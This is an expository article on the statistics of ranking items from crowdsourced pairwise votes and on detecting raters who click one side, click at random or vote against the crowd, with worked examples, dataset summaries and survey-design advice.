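# Detecting adversarial and inattentive raters in crowdsourced pairwise comparisons

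## Ranking by pairwise votes and the raters who distort it

Many rankings come from crowdsourced pairwise comparisons. A rater, who may be a person or a program, sees two items, one on the left and one on the right, and votes for one as the better. The organiser collects thousands of these votes, usually from raters who each see only a fraction of the pairs, and fits a statistical model that gives every item a score. Sorting the items by score produces the common ranking.

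The organiser often knows almost nothing about the raters. Some click without looking, some want a particular item to win, and some look carefully and disagree with everyone else. Methods for finding unusual raters mainly use the votes to measure how strongly a rater favours items shown on the left or the right, and how far the rater's own ranking is from the common one.

Researchers have used pairwise comparisons to judge the quality of images and video, estimate ages from photographs of faces and rank the taste of food, according to *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016). Developers of language models collect the same kind of vote by showing people two answers to one prompt, then train the model on the preferences. On public leaderboards of language models, visitors read answers from two models and vote for the better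 one.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* that people tend to be more reliable when they compare items than when they score them. A lenient expert and a strict novice may agree on which of two items is better and still give them very different scores. Comparing two items at a time is also less work, because most people can put only about five to nine things in order at once. Twenty films are hard to rank all together but easy to judge in pairs.

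### Fitting scores to votes

Code a vote y as +1 if rater u prefers item i to item j, and as −1 if the rater prefers j. The simplest fit looks for scores θ whose differences come as close as possible to the votes:

minimise over θ: Σ (yᵤᵢⱼ − (θᵢ − θⱼ))²

The sum runs over all votes. This is ordinary least squares, and the ranking method based on it is called HodgeRank because *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) analysed it using Hodge theory. Only differences between scores matter, so the scores are normally made to add up to zero. If every pair has received the same number of votes, an item's score is the sum of its mean votes against all the others, divided by the number of items. This is the Borda count of voting theory. Crowd data are rarely this balanced, but least squares still works when some pairs have many votes and others have none,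 provided that some chain of comparisons connects all the items. It also takes little computation, because it requires solving only one system of linear equations, whereas no fast method is known for finding the order that contradicts the fewest votes.

Suppose ten raters each vote once on every pair of three items. A beats B by 8 votes to 2, B beats C by 7 to 3, and A beats C by 9 to 1. The mean votes are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. A's score is then (0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.47, B's is (−0.6 + 0.4)/3 = −0.07, and C's is (−0.8 − 0.4)/3 = −0.40.

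The Bradley–Terry model treats a vote as a chance event instead. It sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ), where πᵢ = exp(θᵢ)

and picks the scores under which the observed votes are most likely. Ernst Zermelo described the model in 1928 for chess tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace its later spread to wine tasting, educational assessment, animal behaviour and the development of language models. A close relative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, replaces the logistic curve with the normal one and in practice usually gives a very similar fit.

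For the three items above, the Bradley–Terry scores are 1.20 for A, −0.18 for B and −1.02 for C. The two methods agree on the order but not on how well one ranking explains the votes:

| Pair | Observed share for the first item | Least-squares score gap | Share it implies | Bradley–Terry score gap | Share it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 0.53 | 77% | 1.38 | 80% |
| B against C | 70% | 0.33 | 67% | 0.84 | 70% |
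| A against C | 90% | 0.87 | 93% | 2.22 | 90% |

Least squares misses every share by about three points, while Bradley–Terry reproduces them almost exactly. So some of the apparent inconsistency under least squares comes from the choice of scale, not the raters. But Bradley–Terry gives an infinite score to any item that wins all its votes, which happens easily when each item has only a few.

A more serious weakness of both fits is that they ignore who cast each vote. In the Bradley–Terry model, once the organiser has chosen which pairs to show, the items' win totals contain all the information the votes provide about the scores, so shuffling the raters' names would not change the result. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) notes that the classical model treats all raters equally and performs badly on crowds whose reliability varies.

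### What one ranking cannot fit

A set of scores can only represent preferences that follow a single order. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. Pairwise votes can violate this by forming a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

The test for a cycle is to add up the mean votes around the triangle, from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. If score differences explain the votes perfectly, the total is zero. In the example it is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.2, and least squares spreads that remainder evenly, about 0.07 to each pair. With a single vote of +1 or −1 on each pair, the total is never zero. Its absolute value is 1 if the three votes fit some order and 3 if they form a cycle. If all three majorities in the example had been 8 to 2 and formed a cycle, every score would have been zero and the remainders would have equaled the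 mean votes.

Jiang and colleagues show that the least-squares fit always splits averaged votes in this way, into a part that a ranking explains and a separate part made only of cycles. They use the size of the cyclic part to judge how reliable the ranking is. The location of the cycles also matters. A crowd of gourmets might have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet almost all of them might prefer the second menu to the first. Their votes would then support a ranking of the two menus, but not of the dishes within each. Larger cycles, which pass through many items without appearing in any triangle, are more serious because they cast doubt on comparisons between items that are far apart. They can arise only when some pairs have no votes.

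If one rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, averaging cancels their votes and the pair looks like a tie. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) therefore keeps each rater's votes separate and counts such a disagreement as a cycle of length two.

Ordinary noise is enough to cause cycles. When all raters follow the Bradley–Terry scores fitted above, three votes, one on each pair, form a cycle about 11% of the time, even though the raters share the same underlying ranking. When raters click at random, the figure is 25%.

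A careless rater can produce a cycle of votes that reflects no opinion about the items. For example, a rater who always clicks left will vote for A over B, B over C and C over A if the first item in each of those pairs is shown on the left.

Sincere disagreement can also produce cycles. Suppose three attentive raters rank three items A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, which Jiang and colleagues cite in warning that cycles need not be errors. A single person can also produce a cycle by judging on several criteria at once.

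In *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) find two explanations in the literature for cyclic preferences: the data may combine people who rank the items differently, or the items may differ in several respects. They also point out that fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to cyclic data can bias the ranking, because the model gives each item a single score and no set of such scores can reproduce a cycle. In research on training language models, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) models the cyclic part of human preferences alongside the ranking rather than discarding it as noise.

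An organiser therefore cannot determine from averaged votes alone why they contain cycles, and also needs to know who cast each vote and which side each item was on. Xu and colleagues use this information to split the cycles into parts due to personal rankings, position bias and noise. Their model gives each rater a deviation δ from the common scores and a lean γ towards one side.

### Five kinds of rater

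The literature uses "spammer", "malicious", "adversarial" and "abnormal" loosely, and often one word describes both what a rater did and why. Five narrower terms separate the behavior from the reason for it.

A *one-sided clicker* always or nearly always chooses the same side. In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) describe such raters as extremely careless people, or robots posing as people, who want to collect their pay quickly. They also describe a milder case, in which a rater judges easy pairs properly but falls back on one side when tired or confused. That rater has a position bias but is not a one-sided clicker.

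A *random clicker* casts votes that depend on neither the items nor the side they appear on. Crowd-BT, a 2013 extension of Bradley–Terry that estimates each rater's quality, has a similar category called "spammer". Random clickers mostly shrink the differences between scores. If ten of them join the ten raters in the example and their votes split evenly, every least-squares score halves but the order stays the same.

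A *reversed rater* mostly votes against the common ranking, for whatever reason. Each reversed rater does more damage. If raters who always vote C over B over A join the original ten, the sixth lifts C above B, and the seventh puts C at the top, even though A still beats C by 9 votes to 8. By then the majorities form a cycle, with B over A, A over C and C over B.

A *manipulator* votes insincerely to change the result, while an *honest dissenter* votes sincerely and attentively but ranks the items differently from the majority.

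"Reversed" describes a rater's votes, while "manipulator" describes a rater's intent, and neither implies the other. A rater who is asked to pick the older face but misreads the question and keeps picking the younger one will look reversed without meaning any harm. A manipulator who cares about only one item can vote with the majority on everything else and never look reversed. An honest dissenter may disagree with the majority on a few items or on nearly all of them.

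Published accounts do not always separate how a rater votes from why. In Crowd-BT, a "malicious" rater is one who gives the wrong answer most of the time, but wrong answers alone do not establish a motive. Xu and colleagues show one rater of face photographs whose order is largely the reverse of the common one, call that rater clearly adversarial and recommend removal. The votes show the reversal, but the motive is a guess, perhaps a good one. In the same illustration, a second rater also departs far from the common ranking but correctly puts a 51-year-old above a 46-year-old, a pair the crowd gets wrong. Two years later, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) were more careful in *From Social to Individuals*. They stressed that one-sided and random clickers are not adversaries, and that a single quality number per rater is too coarse to capture how people differ.

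Honest dissent is more plausible on some questions than on others. Xie and colleagues assume that couriers who disagree about the difficulty of a delivery route differ in expertise rather than taste, which seems reasonable for a question with a factual answer. The same assumption would make little sense for a vote on which university is more attractive.

### Four datasets

Much of the evidence on detecting adversarial and inattentive raters comes from four collections of crowd votes, all of which Xu and colleagues used in their work on false discoveries.

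| Dataset | Items | Raters | Votes | Question | Known true order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Age | 30 photos | 94 | 14,011 | Which person is older? | Yes, from real ages |
| Reading Level | 490 texts | 346 | 8,000 | Which text is harder to read? | Partly, from difficulty levels with many ties |
| Image Quality | 240 images | 342 | 52,043 | Which image has better quality? | None reported |
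| World College | 261 colleges | 340 | 8,823 | Which college is more attractive to attend? | No, a matter of taste |

The Human Age photographs come from FG-NET, a public collection, and volunteers compared them on the platform ChinaCrowds. Reading Level is a subset of the data behind Crowd-BT, with votes from the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) describes what appears to be a slightly different version of the same data, with 491 paragraphs and 7,898 votes, in which every paragraph has a difficulty level from 1 to 12. Two paragraphs at the same level have no correct order, so the paper accepts either. The Image Quality set consists of 15 original pictures, each with 15 distorted versions, from the research collections LIVE and IVC. The World College votes were collected through the website Allourideas from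 raters in several countries, including the United States, Spain and Japan.

The four datasets differ greatly in how much they reveal about any one rater. Human Age and Image Quality have about 150 votes per rater, while World College has 26 and Reading Level has 23. The votes in those last two are also spread over far more pairs, 33,930 possible pairs of colleges and almost 120,000 possible pairs of texts, so most pairs have no votes. The average pair in Human Age has 32 votes, which makes it much easier to support a claim that a rater's taste differs from the crowd's.

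None of the four datasets records which raters were careless, which were dishonest and which simply had different opinions. Even in Human Age, the ground truth covers only the photographs.

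## Collecting votes so that careless raters can be seen

Before voting starts, an organiser can make careless raters easier to detect by setting up the software to place items in random positions, select no answer in advance, show some pairs twice and collect enough votes from each rater. If these steps are skipped, statistical analysis cannot make up for most of them later.

### Random sides

Suppose the software lists items alphabetically, so that A always appears to the left of B and C, and B to the left of C. A rater who clicks left on all three pairs votes for A over B, B over C and A over C. Those votes form a perfectly consistent ranking and look exactly like the votes of someone who studied the items and likes A best. If the whole crowd slightly favors the left side, that bias enters the common scores and A ranks higher than it should.

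Tossing a coin to decide which item in each pair appears on the left breaks this link. A rater who always clicks left now votes for a random item, so their votes on the three pairs among any three items form a cycle a quarter of the time, as a random clicker's do. A rater with no position bias clicks left about half the time, however strong their tastes, because the coin decides where their preferred item appears. The organiser can therefore test for position bias by counting left clicks, without knowing anything about the items. The software must save the side clicked with every vote, because a list of winners and losers doesn't include it.

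Counting how often a rater chooses A reveals little about position bias if placement was not random. Raters who made aesthetic comparisons for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) chose the option labelled A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. If the labels were assigned at random, the rater at 70% may well have a position bias, but if the better items tended to be A, that rater may simply have judged well.

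Random placement does not stop people from favoring one side. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reran eight published surveys in which people choose between two profiles, for example of political candidates or housing developments. In five of the eight, they found a preference for one side that was significant at the 5% level, even after dropping people who failed an attention check. The effects were small, but even a slight preference shared by many people would conflict with Xu and colleagues' assumption that most raters have exactly zero position bias.

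### The default button

Xu and colleagues examined the Image Quality votes on pictures derived from one of the 15 originals. Their method flagged 20 raters, of whom 13 had clicked left every time and none had clicked right every time. If each of the 13 had picked a side at random, the chance of all of them picking the same side would have been 1 in 4,096. The researchers then checked the platform and found that it selected the left button by default, which they say led some lazy raters to cheat.

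The votes are not enough evidence to call the 13 raters cheats. When the platform preselects the left button, a rater who moves on without choosing votes left. Some of the 13 presumably wanted to be paid without doing the work. Others may have thought they were skipping a pair they could not decide, or may not have noticed that an answer was already selected. The votes would be identical in each case. A rater who chose properly when the pictures clearly differed, and moved on when they did not, would favor the left less strongly.

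The organiser is right to keep such votes out of the ranking, since they contain almost no information about the pictures. Refusing to pay the raters, or banning them, is harder to justify when the interface partly caused the pattern. A better design starts with neither button selected, waits for the rater to choose, and offers a separate "can't tell" button. The drawback is that some raters who relied on the default will start clicking at random, which is harder to spot than a long run of lefts.

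### Showing a pair twice

Repeating a pair later in the session tests whether a rater gives the same answer again. The organiser should swap the sides the second time, because a rater who always clicks the same side would otherwise choose the same item twice and look perfectly reliable. With the sides swapped, that rater will choose the other item on every repeat.

Careful people do not get a perfect score either. Clayton and colleagues showed respondents five pairs of profiles and then the first pair again with its sides swapped. On average 77% chose the same profile both times, with a range from 73.0% to 80.7% across the eight surveys. None of the 9,472 people in their studies reported noticing a repeat. If a rater has a real preference and votes against it by mistake with probability τ, independently each time, the two votes agree when both are right or both are wrong:

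P(same choice) = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

At 75% agreement, τ is about 15%, so people who had passed an attention check still gave roughly one vote in seven to the wrong profile.

Agreement can be lower still when the items are long or the sessions are further apart. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Their judgments were inconsistent on pairs where they had originally found one answer only slightly better, so the researchers left those pairs out of later tests. Repeats work best on pairs with a clear winner, because a change of mind on a close pair may only mean that the rater had no real preference.

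A random clicker repeats their earlier choice half the time and a typical careful rater does so 77% of the time, so one repeated pair reveals very little about a rater. An organiser needs about 25 repeated pairs per rater to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart with a test at the 5% significance level.

Repeats are more useful for measuring a whole crowd. In three studies, Clayton and colleagues decided at random whether to swap the sides of the repeated pair, and people were two to three percentage points more consistent when the sides stayed the same. A rater who always clicks the same side will give matching answers on every unswapped repeat and conflicting answers on every swapped one. If such raters alone caused the gap, they made up about 2–3% of respondents.

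### Known answers and attention checks

A rater who is consistently wrong passes both kinds of repeat. To find one, the organiser needs pairs with a known answer, such as photographs of a child and a pensioner in the Human Age task. If the software places items at random, the different raters should do roughly as follows:

| Rater | Repeat, same sides | Repeat, sides swapped | Pair with a known answer |
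|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided clicker | Always the same item | Never the same item | Right half the time |
| Random clicker | Same item half the time | Same item half the time | Right half the time |
| Rater who misread the question | Usually the same item | Usually the same item | Usually wrong |
| Manipulator promoting one item | Usually the same item | Usually the same item | Usually right |
| Honest dissenter | Usually the same item | Usually the same item | Usually right, if the answer is a fact |

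Manipulators can answer the obvious pairs correctly and save their dishonest votes for the item they care about. Questions of taste, such as the one about colleges, have no known answers, so for these an organiser can use attention checks that tell the rater which answer to give.

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recruited 86 people through Prolific, a site that supplies research participants. Each person answered ten questions with "yes", "maybe" or "no", plus one control question to check that they understood the task and were paying attention. The researchers excluded the six who failed the control question. A random answer to it has a one-in-three chance of being right, so if all six were answering at random, about three others who did the same probably passed.

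With more attention checks, raters can be allowed an occasional mistake. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) had people label posts about well-being in batches of 30, each with three attention checks, and excluded anyone who failed two of the three. If careful raters fail 5% of checks, excluding people after one failure would remove 14% of them, while the two-failure rule would remove fewer than 1%. In a left-or-right task, however, the two-failure rule would also keep half of the people who click at random.

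Honest raters do fail these checks, and some checks are easy to fail. Clayton and colleagues used one that describes a choice between university applicants and then, several sentences in, tells people to ignore the question on the next screen and choose neither. In one of their surveys, they classed 76 of 205 people as inattentive. When these people made the same choices again a week later, they gave the same answer 69% of the time, compared with 81% for the attentive group. Random clicking would have given 50%. About three in five of the inattentive group being as consistent as the attentive group, with the rest clicking at random, would produce the 69%. If so, excluding all 76 would have removed more usable raters than random clickers.

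### Response times and raters who use language models

Response times can reveal careless raters, such as one who compares two long texts in two seconds. They are less useful for photographs, which an honest rater may judge almost at once, so it is safer to compare a rater's time with other people's times on the same pair. A long response time doesn't show that a rater was careful, because they may have left the window open or asked a chatbot.

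Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of chatbot use, mainly repeated copying and pasting and people's own admissions. They suspected 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% of those who took the same five-minute survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. A filter for hasty answers would have missed most of the suspected users. Their median time was 607 seconds, against 372 for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant.

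A multiple-choice comprehension question did better. Only 67.4% of the suspected users got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin found that leading chatbots answered the question correctly, so they suspect that people pasted chatbot text into the open questions but clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice ones themselves.

A chatbot saves a rater little effort in comparing two faces, but more in comparing two long texts. Much of the evidence on chatbot use comes from written answers. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* relied on keystroke records from 928 participants on Prolific, and a rater who only clicks leaves no such record. An organiser can still log whether raters copy the text of an item, as *Whose Assessment of Distress?* did. Frequent switching to another browser tab is a weaker signal, because people do that for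 many reasons.

Making chatbots harder to use does not guarantee careful work. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of respondents may still have used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

Some raters may be autonomous AI agents, which can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. Researchers disagree about how many of these agents take part in online studies. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (April 2026) tested 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and detected agents in 11–16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures,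 with 6% to 41% of participants failing AI-detection tests across seven platforms.

There are reasons to doubt both sets of figures. In the second study, 2.4% of people tested in person also failed, and distracted people at home may well fail more often than people supervised by a researcher. The first study depends on a detection tool from Prolific, which also paid for the research. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that an agent could evade detection, said in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not released the tool to them.

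Most of the responses that Prolific's tool flagged were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts that ordinary checks still catch. When the same researchers ran three chatbots through the survey, the chatbots scored better than people on nearly all the quality measures. Passing quality checks is therefore still good evidence that a rater was not careless, but weak evidence that the rater was human.

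Repeated pairs do not solve the problem of raters who consult a chatbot. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models changed about 14% of their pairwise verdicts when asked again. People in Clayton and colleagues' surveys changed their answers more often, though the tasks were different. Xu and Malkin found that suspected chatbot answers resembled one another more than human answers did. If many raters consult the same model, their votes could pull the common ranking towards that model's preferences and make the remaining human raters look unusual.

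### How many votes each rater casts

With random placement, the simplest test for position bias compares a rater's share of left clicks with one half. Let p be the share of left clicks the rater would make in the long run. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the bias, the number of votes needed is approximately

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

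The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a rater who clicks left 70% of the time, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.84 × 0.458 = 1.365. Dividing by 0.2 and squaring gives 46.6, so the organiser needs 47 votes from that rater.

If left-right order is randomized, a rater who clicks left without looking on a share s of the pairs, and judges the rest properly, will on average choose left on 0.5 + s/2 of all pairs. A 70:30 split in favor of left therefore suggests that such a rater didn't look at about 40% of the pairs.

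| Left-to-right split | Share of votes cast without looking | Votes needed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 80% | 10 |
| 80:20 | 60% | 20 |
| 70:30 | 40% | 47 |
| 60:40 | 20% | 194 |
| 55:45 | 10% | 780 |

The average rater in Human Age or Image Quality casts about 150 votes, enough to detect a left-right split of about 61:39. In Reading Level the average is 23 votes, and only a split of about 78:22 or worse is detectable with the same power. A rater with 23 votes could click left without looking on half the pairs and still go undetected about one time in three. A rater who casts only five votes can never fail the test, because five clicks on the same side happen by chance 1 time in 16, which is more than 5%. Xu and colleagues gave each rater between 100 and 500 votes in their validation simulation. Estimating a rater's personal ranking of 30 items takes more votes than estimating a preference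 for one side.

With a fixed budget, the organiser can get more votes per rater only by using fewer raters. If each rater cast 47 votes, Reading Level's 8,000 votes would need 170 raters instead of 346, and if each cast 194, they would need only 41. Each careless rater would then do more damage, and the crowd would represent a narrower range of opinion. Longer sessions also tire people, and tired raters are among those who keep choosing the same side. Inviting the same people back for several short sessions avoids some of the fatigue, as long as the platform can link each person's votes across sessions.

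## Detecting raters who favour one side

The simplest way to find one-sided raters is to count each rater's left and right clicks and exclude anyone whose split is too uneven. Khanna, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *Picturing Perceptions*, where they asked 283 American adults to pick the person more likely to have higher earnings from pairs of faces. Each participant saw 68 pairs with the sides randomized, and the researchers excluded anyone who picked the same side more than 90% of the time.

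That rule catches only the worst cases. Someone who clicked left without looking on 60% of the pairs would choose left about 54 times out of 68, or 80% of the time, and stay in the data. The rule can also remove unbiased raters who cast few votes. An unbiased rater who casts six votes will put all six on the same side 1 time in 32.

A cut-off on the click ratio, even one that allows for the number of votes, cannot separate raters who match on both. In the Reading Level data, raters 69 and 57 each cast six votes and clicked left every time. Xu and colleagues compared those votes with the common ranking and found that rater 69 matched it on three of the six pairs and rater 57 on five. Their method flagged only rater 69.

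A rater who picks the harder text five times out of six may well have read the texts and clicked left so often only because the harder one happened to be there. But six votes are weak evidence. A rater who always clicks left without reading would match the ranking on at least five of six pairs 11% of the time, and a careful rater who normally agrees with the ranking on 80% of pairs would match it on three or fewer 10% of the time. The example shows that the click ratio doesn't measure agreement with the ranking, but it doesn't show that the method judged either rater correctly.

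### Adding a side term for each rater

Xu and colleagues add one number per rater to the least-squares model. Code a vote y as +1 if the rater clicks left and −1 if the rater clicks right. Then

y = θ_left − θ_right + γ + ε

The difference θ_left − θ_right is the part of the vote that comes from the items, and it uses the same scores for every rater. Each rater has their own position bias γ, which is the same for every pair they see. It is positive if the rater favours the left side and negative if they favour the right. The last term, ε, is random noise, which covers slips and ordinary indecision. This version of the model has no preference deviation δ, so a rater's unusual tastes also count as noise.

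Votes run from −1 to +1, so a γ of 0.4 raises the share of left clicks by 20 percentage points. The researchers assume that γ is exactly zero for most raters, because the side should not affect a careful person's choice when the software places items at random.

If the common scores are known, the least-squares estimate of γ is the average of whatever the scores leave unexplained in a rater's votes:

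γ = average of [y − (θ_left − θ_right)]

Suppose two raters see each pair of the three items scored earlier (A at 0.47, B at −0.07 and C at −0.40) twice, and both click left all six times. The first rater sees each pair once in each order, so the score differences cancel out and γ is 1. The second sees the higher-scoring item on the left every time except once, when C appears to the left of B. The differences then average 0.47, which leaves a γ of 0.53, so the items account for almost half of the second rater's apparent lean.

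Over a long session with random placement, the score differences nearly cancel for every rater, and γ is close to the number of left clicks minus right clicks, divided by the total. Accounting for the items still helps because it removes some of the variation in the votes. With the same three items, this means detecting a rater with a 70:30 split takes about 33 votes instead of 47.

Subtracting the items' quality matters more when the better item appears more often on one side. In *PerSo* (2026), a study of social intelligence in persuasion, people chose between two persuaders, and the correct answer appeared second in most of the cases they saw. The subtraction can correct for such an imbalance as long as the better item sometimes appears on each side.

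In practice the organiser doesn't know the common scores in advance, and biased raters have already influenced them, so the method fits θ and γ together. Xu and colleagues show that this is equivalent to removing the part of the votes that some set of item scores could explain, then fitting γ to the remainder, which is the cyclic part. The fitted γ measures how much of the cyclic part a constant lean to one side can explain.

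The method penalizes the size of γ to keep most values at exactly zero. If the common scores are held fixed, a rater's γ stays at zero until their unexplained lean, summed over all their votes, exceeds the penalty. The totals are 6 and 3.2 for the two raters in the example, but a slight lean over hundreds of votes can add up to much more. Lowering the penalty flags more raters, and a procedure called the knockoff filter determines where to stop.

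In the World College results, some flags rested on little evidence. One flagged rater had clicked left 253 times and right 324 times. An unbiased rater would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.3% of the time, so one such case among 340 raters could easily arise by chance. The method also flagged a rater with only one vote, another with two and another with three. A single vote is always 100% on one side, so it can't be evidence of a habit.

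### Raters who are careless only some of the time

Xu and colleagues call one-sided clickers "the bad" and raters who fall back on one side only when tired or confused "the ugly". An organiser can often spot a one-sided clicker by scrolling through the votes, but a partly careless rater is much harder to find this way. Suppose such a rater judges 120 clear pairs properly and clicks left on 80 difficult ones. The proper votes split evenly between the sides on average, so the record contains about 140 left clicks and 60 right clicks, mixed together with few long runs. The careless votes also fall on pairs where neither answer looks obviously wrong. Testing the rater on pairs with known answers will not help either, because organisers choose easy pairs for these tests.

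In the Human Age data, the method flagged 17 of the 94 raters. Four of them show the range:

| Rater | Left clicks | Right clicks | Share on the favored side | γ from the counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 63 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 70 | 191 | 9 | 96% | 0.91 |
| 12 | 90 | 270 | 75% | −0.50 |
| 34 | 32 | 48 | 60% | −0.20 |

Rater 51 is easy to spot without a statistical model. Rater 70 clicked right nine times, so a rule that flags only people who never change sides would miss this rater, but a 90% threshold would not. Rater 12, with 90 left clicks and 270 right clicks, falls well below that threshold. Chance would almost never produce such an uneven split over 360 votes, but we would expect it from somebody who clicked right without looking on half the pairs.

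It is unclear whether rater 34 favours one side, because an unbiased rater would produce a split at least as uneven as 32:48 about 9% of the time. The photographs may have made the lean look stronger than the counts do, or the flag may be a false alarm. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the partly careless raters they flagged may be good ones.

A 90% threshold would have caught only eight of the 17. The nine it missed had cast 1,073 votes, compared with 572 from the eight it would have caught. Partly careless raters can therefore be the larger problem, because nothing stops them from voting for a long time.

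Nobody knows how many of the 17 flags were right, because there is no record of which raters were careless. The researchers could only judge whether the flagged raters' click counts looked suspicious. That check is partly circular, since the method had flagged those raters for favouring one side.

### FactorBT: a mixture of two kinds of vote

*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* proposes a different model, FactorBT, in which each vote comes either from the items or from features that should be irrelevant. Screen position is one such feature, and the background design of a web page is another. The probability that a rater prefers item i to item j is

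P(i over j) = w · f(θᵢ − θⱼ) + (1 − w) · f(⟨x, r⟩)

Here f is the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, and w is the share of votes that the rater bases on the items. The list x describes the irrelevant features, with +1 for a feature only item i has and −1 for one only item j has. The list r holds the rater's reactions to those features, and ⟨x, r⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in x and r. The original paper writes w as f(γₖ), but that γ is not a position bias.

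If position is the only feature, the formula becomes

P(left) = w · f(θ_left − θ_right) + (1 − w) · f(r)

One-sided and random clickers both have a w near 0, but r is large (positive or negative) for one-sided clickers and near 0 for random ones. FactorBT thus separates how often a rater ignores the items from how strongly the rater favours one side when ignoring them. A 70:30 split between left and right clicks could come from a rater who ignores the items on 40% of pairs and always clicks left on those, or from one who ignores them on 80% and clicks left on three quarters of those. Click counts alone don't distinguish these two raters, but the first agrees with the common ranking much more often.

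The two models make different predictions about a partly careless rater. Suppose a careful rater would choose the clearly better item 95% of the time, and a partly careless one has a 70:30 lean to the left. The expected shares of left clicks are:

| Pair | Careful rater | Linear model, γ = 0.4 | FactorBT, clicking left without looking on 40% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left item clearly better | 95% | 115% | 97% |
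| Items equally good | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Left item clearly worse | 5% | 25% | 43% |

The linear model adds the same 20 points to every pair, which produces an impossible 115% on the first line. FactorBT avoids that, but implies that the rater is just as likely to stop looking on an easy pair as on a hard one. Xu and colleagues describe a rater who clicks as usual on pairs with a clear difference, and so would stay near 95% and 5% there. Neither model fits that rater. Moving γ inside the logistic curve, as f(θ_left − θ_right + γ), would come closer. A γ that gives 70% on equal items would give 98% and 11% on the two clear pairs.

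FactorBT fits a rater who looks away at random, such as someone watching television. The additive model with a logistic curve suits a rater who looks at every pair but chooses by side when the items are close. With enough votes from a rater, an organiser could tell which kind they are by checking whether they still favour one side on easy pairs.

One test of FactorBT used a larger version of the reading data, with 624 raters and 13,856 comparisons, and added simulated raters who always chose the left passage, up to the number of real raters. FactorBT was the only method whose accuracy stayed stable. In another test, raters compared the first page of Google's results with the fifth page of Yandex's, so the better answer was known. FactorBT was again the most robust as the number of raters who always chose the left side grew.

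The results were less clear when the researchers added a mixture of left-clickers and raters who always chose Yandex. FactorBT and Crowd-BT both kept the better search engine ahead, but Crowd-BT looked more stable, even though it has no term for either bias. The researchers say this case needs further study.

These tests all measured the quality of the ranking. Identifying individual raters is harder. In a simulation with 100 raters and about 40 votes from each, the estimates of how much raters relied on the items correlated at 0.81 with the true values. For the raters' reactions to each of two irrelevant features, the correlation was about 0.5. The simulated votes followed FactorBT exactly, so real raters would probably be harder to measure.

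Models that give each rater a single quality score cannot identify position bias. Crowd-BT gives a rater who always picks the same side about the same score as one who picks at random, because both match the ranking about half the time. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also leaves screen position out of its model of rater reliability. An organiser who uses such a model has to test for position bias separately.

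### How common side preferences are

Whether we can assume that most raters have no position bias depends on the task, as market researchers found long before crowdsourcing. Work on crowdsourced rankings often cites *Position Bias in Paired Product Tests* (R. L. Day, 1969) as the early source. Yet *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater* (Hunt, 1993) reports that Day found no order bias in 15 paired tests of six experimental foods. Day suggested that order matters mainly when products are hard to tell apart, and that his foods may have been too different for an order effect to show. He then ran a small test of this idea with 85 people per comparison. Order had no effect when the two products clearly differed, and a slight but statistically insignificant effect when they were identical.

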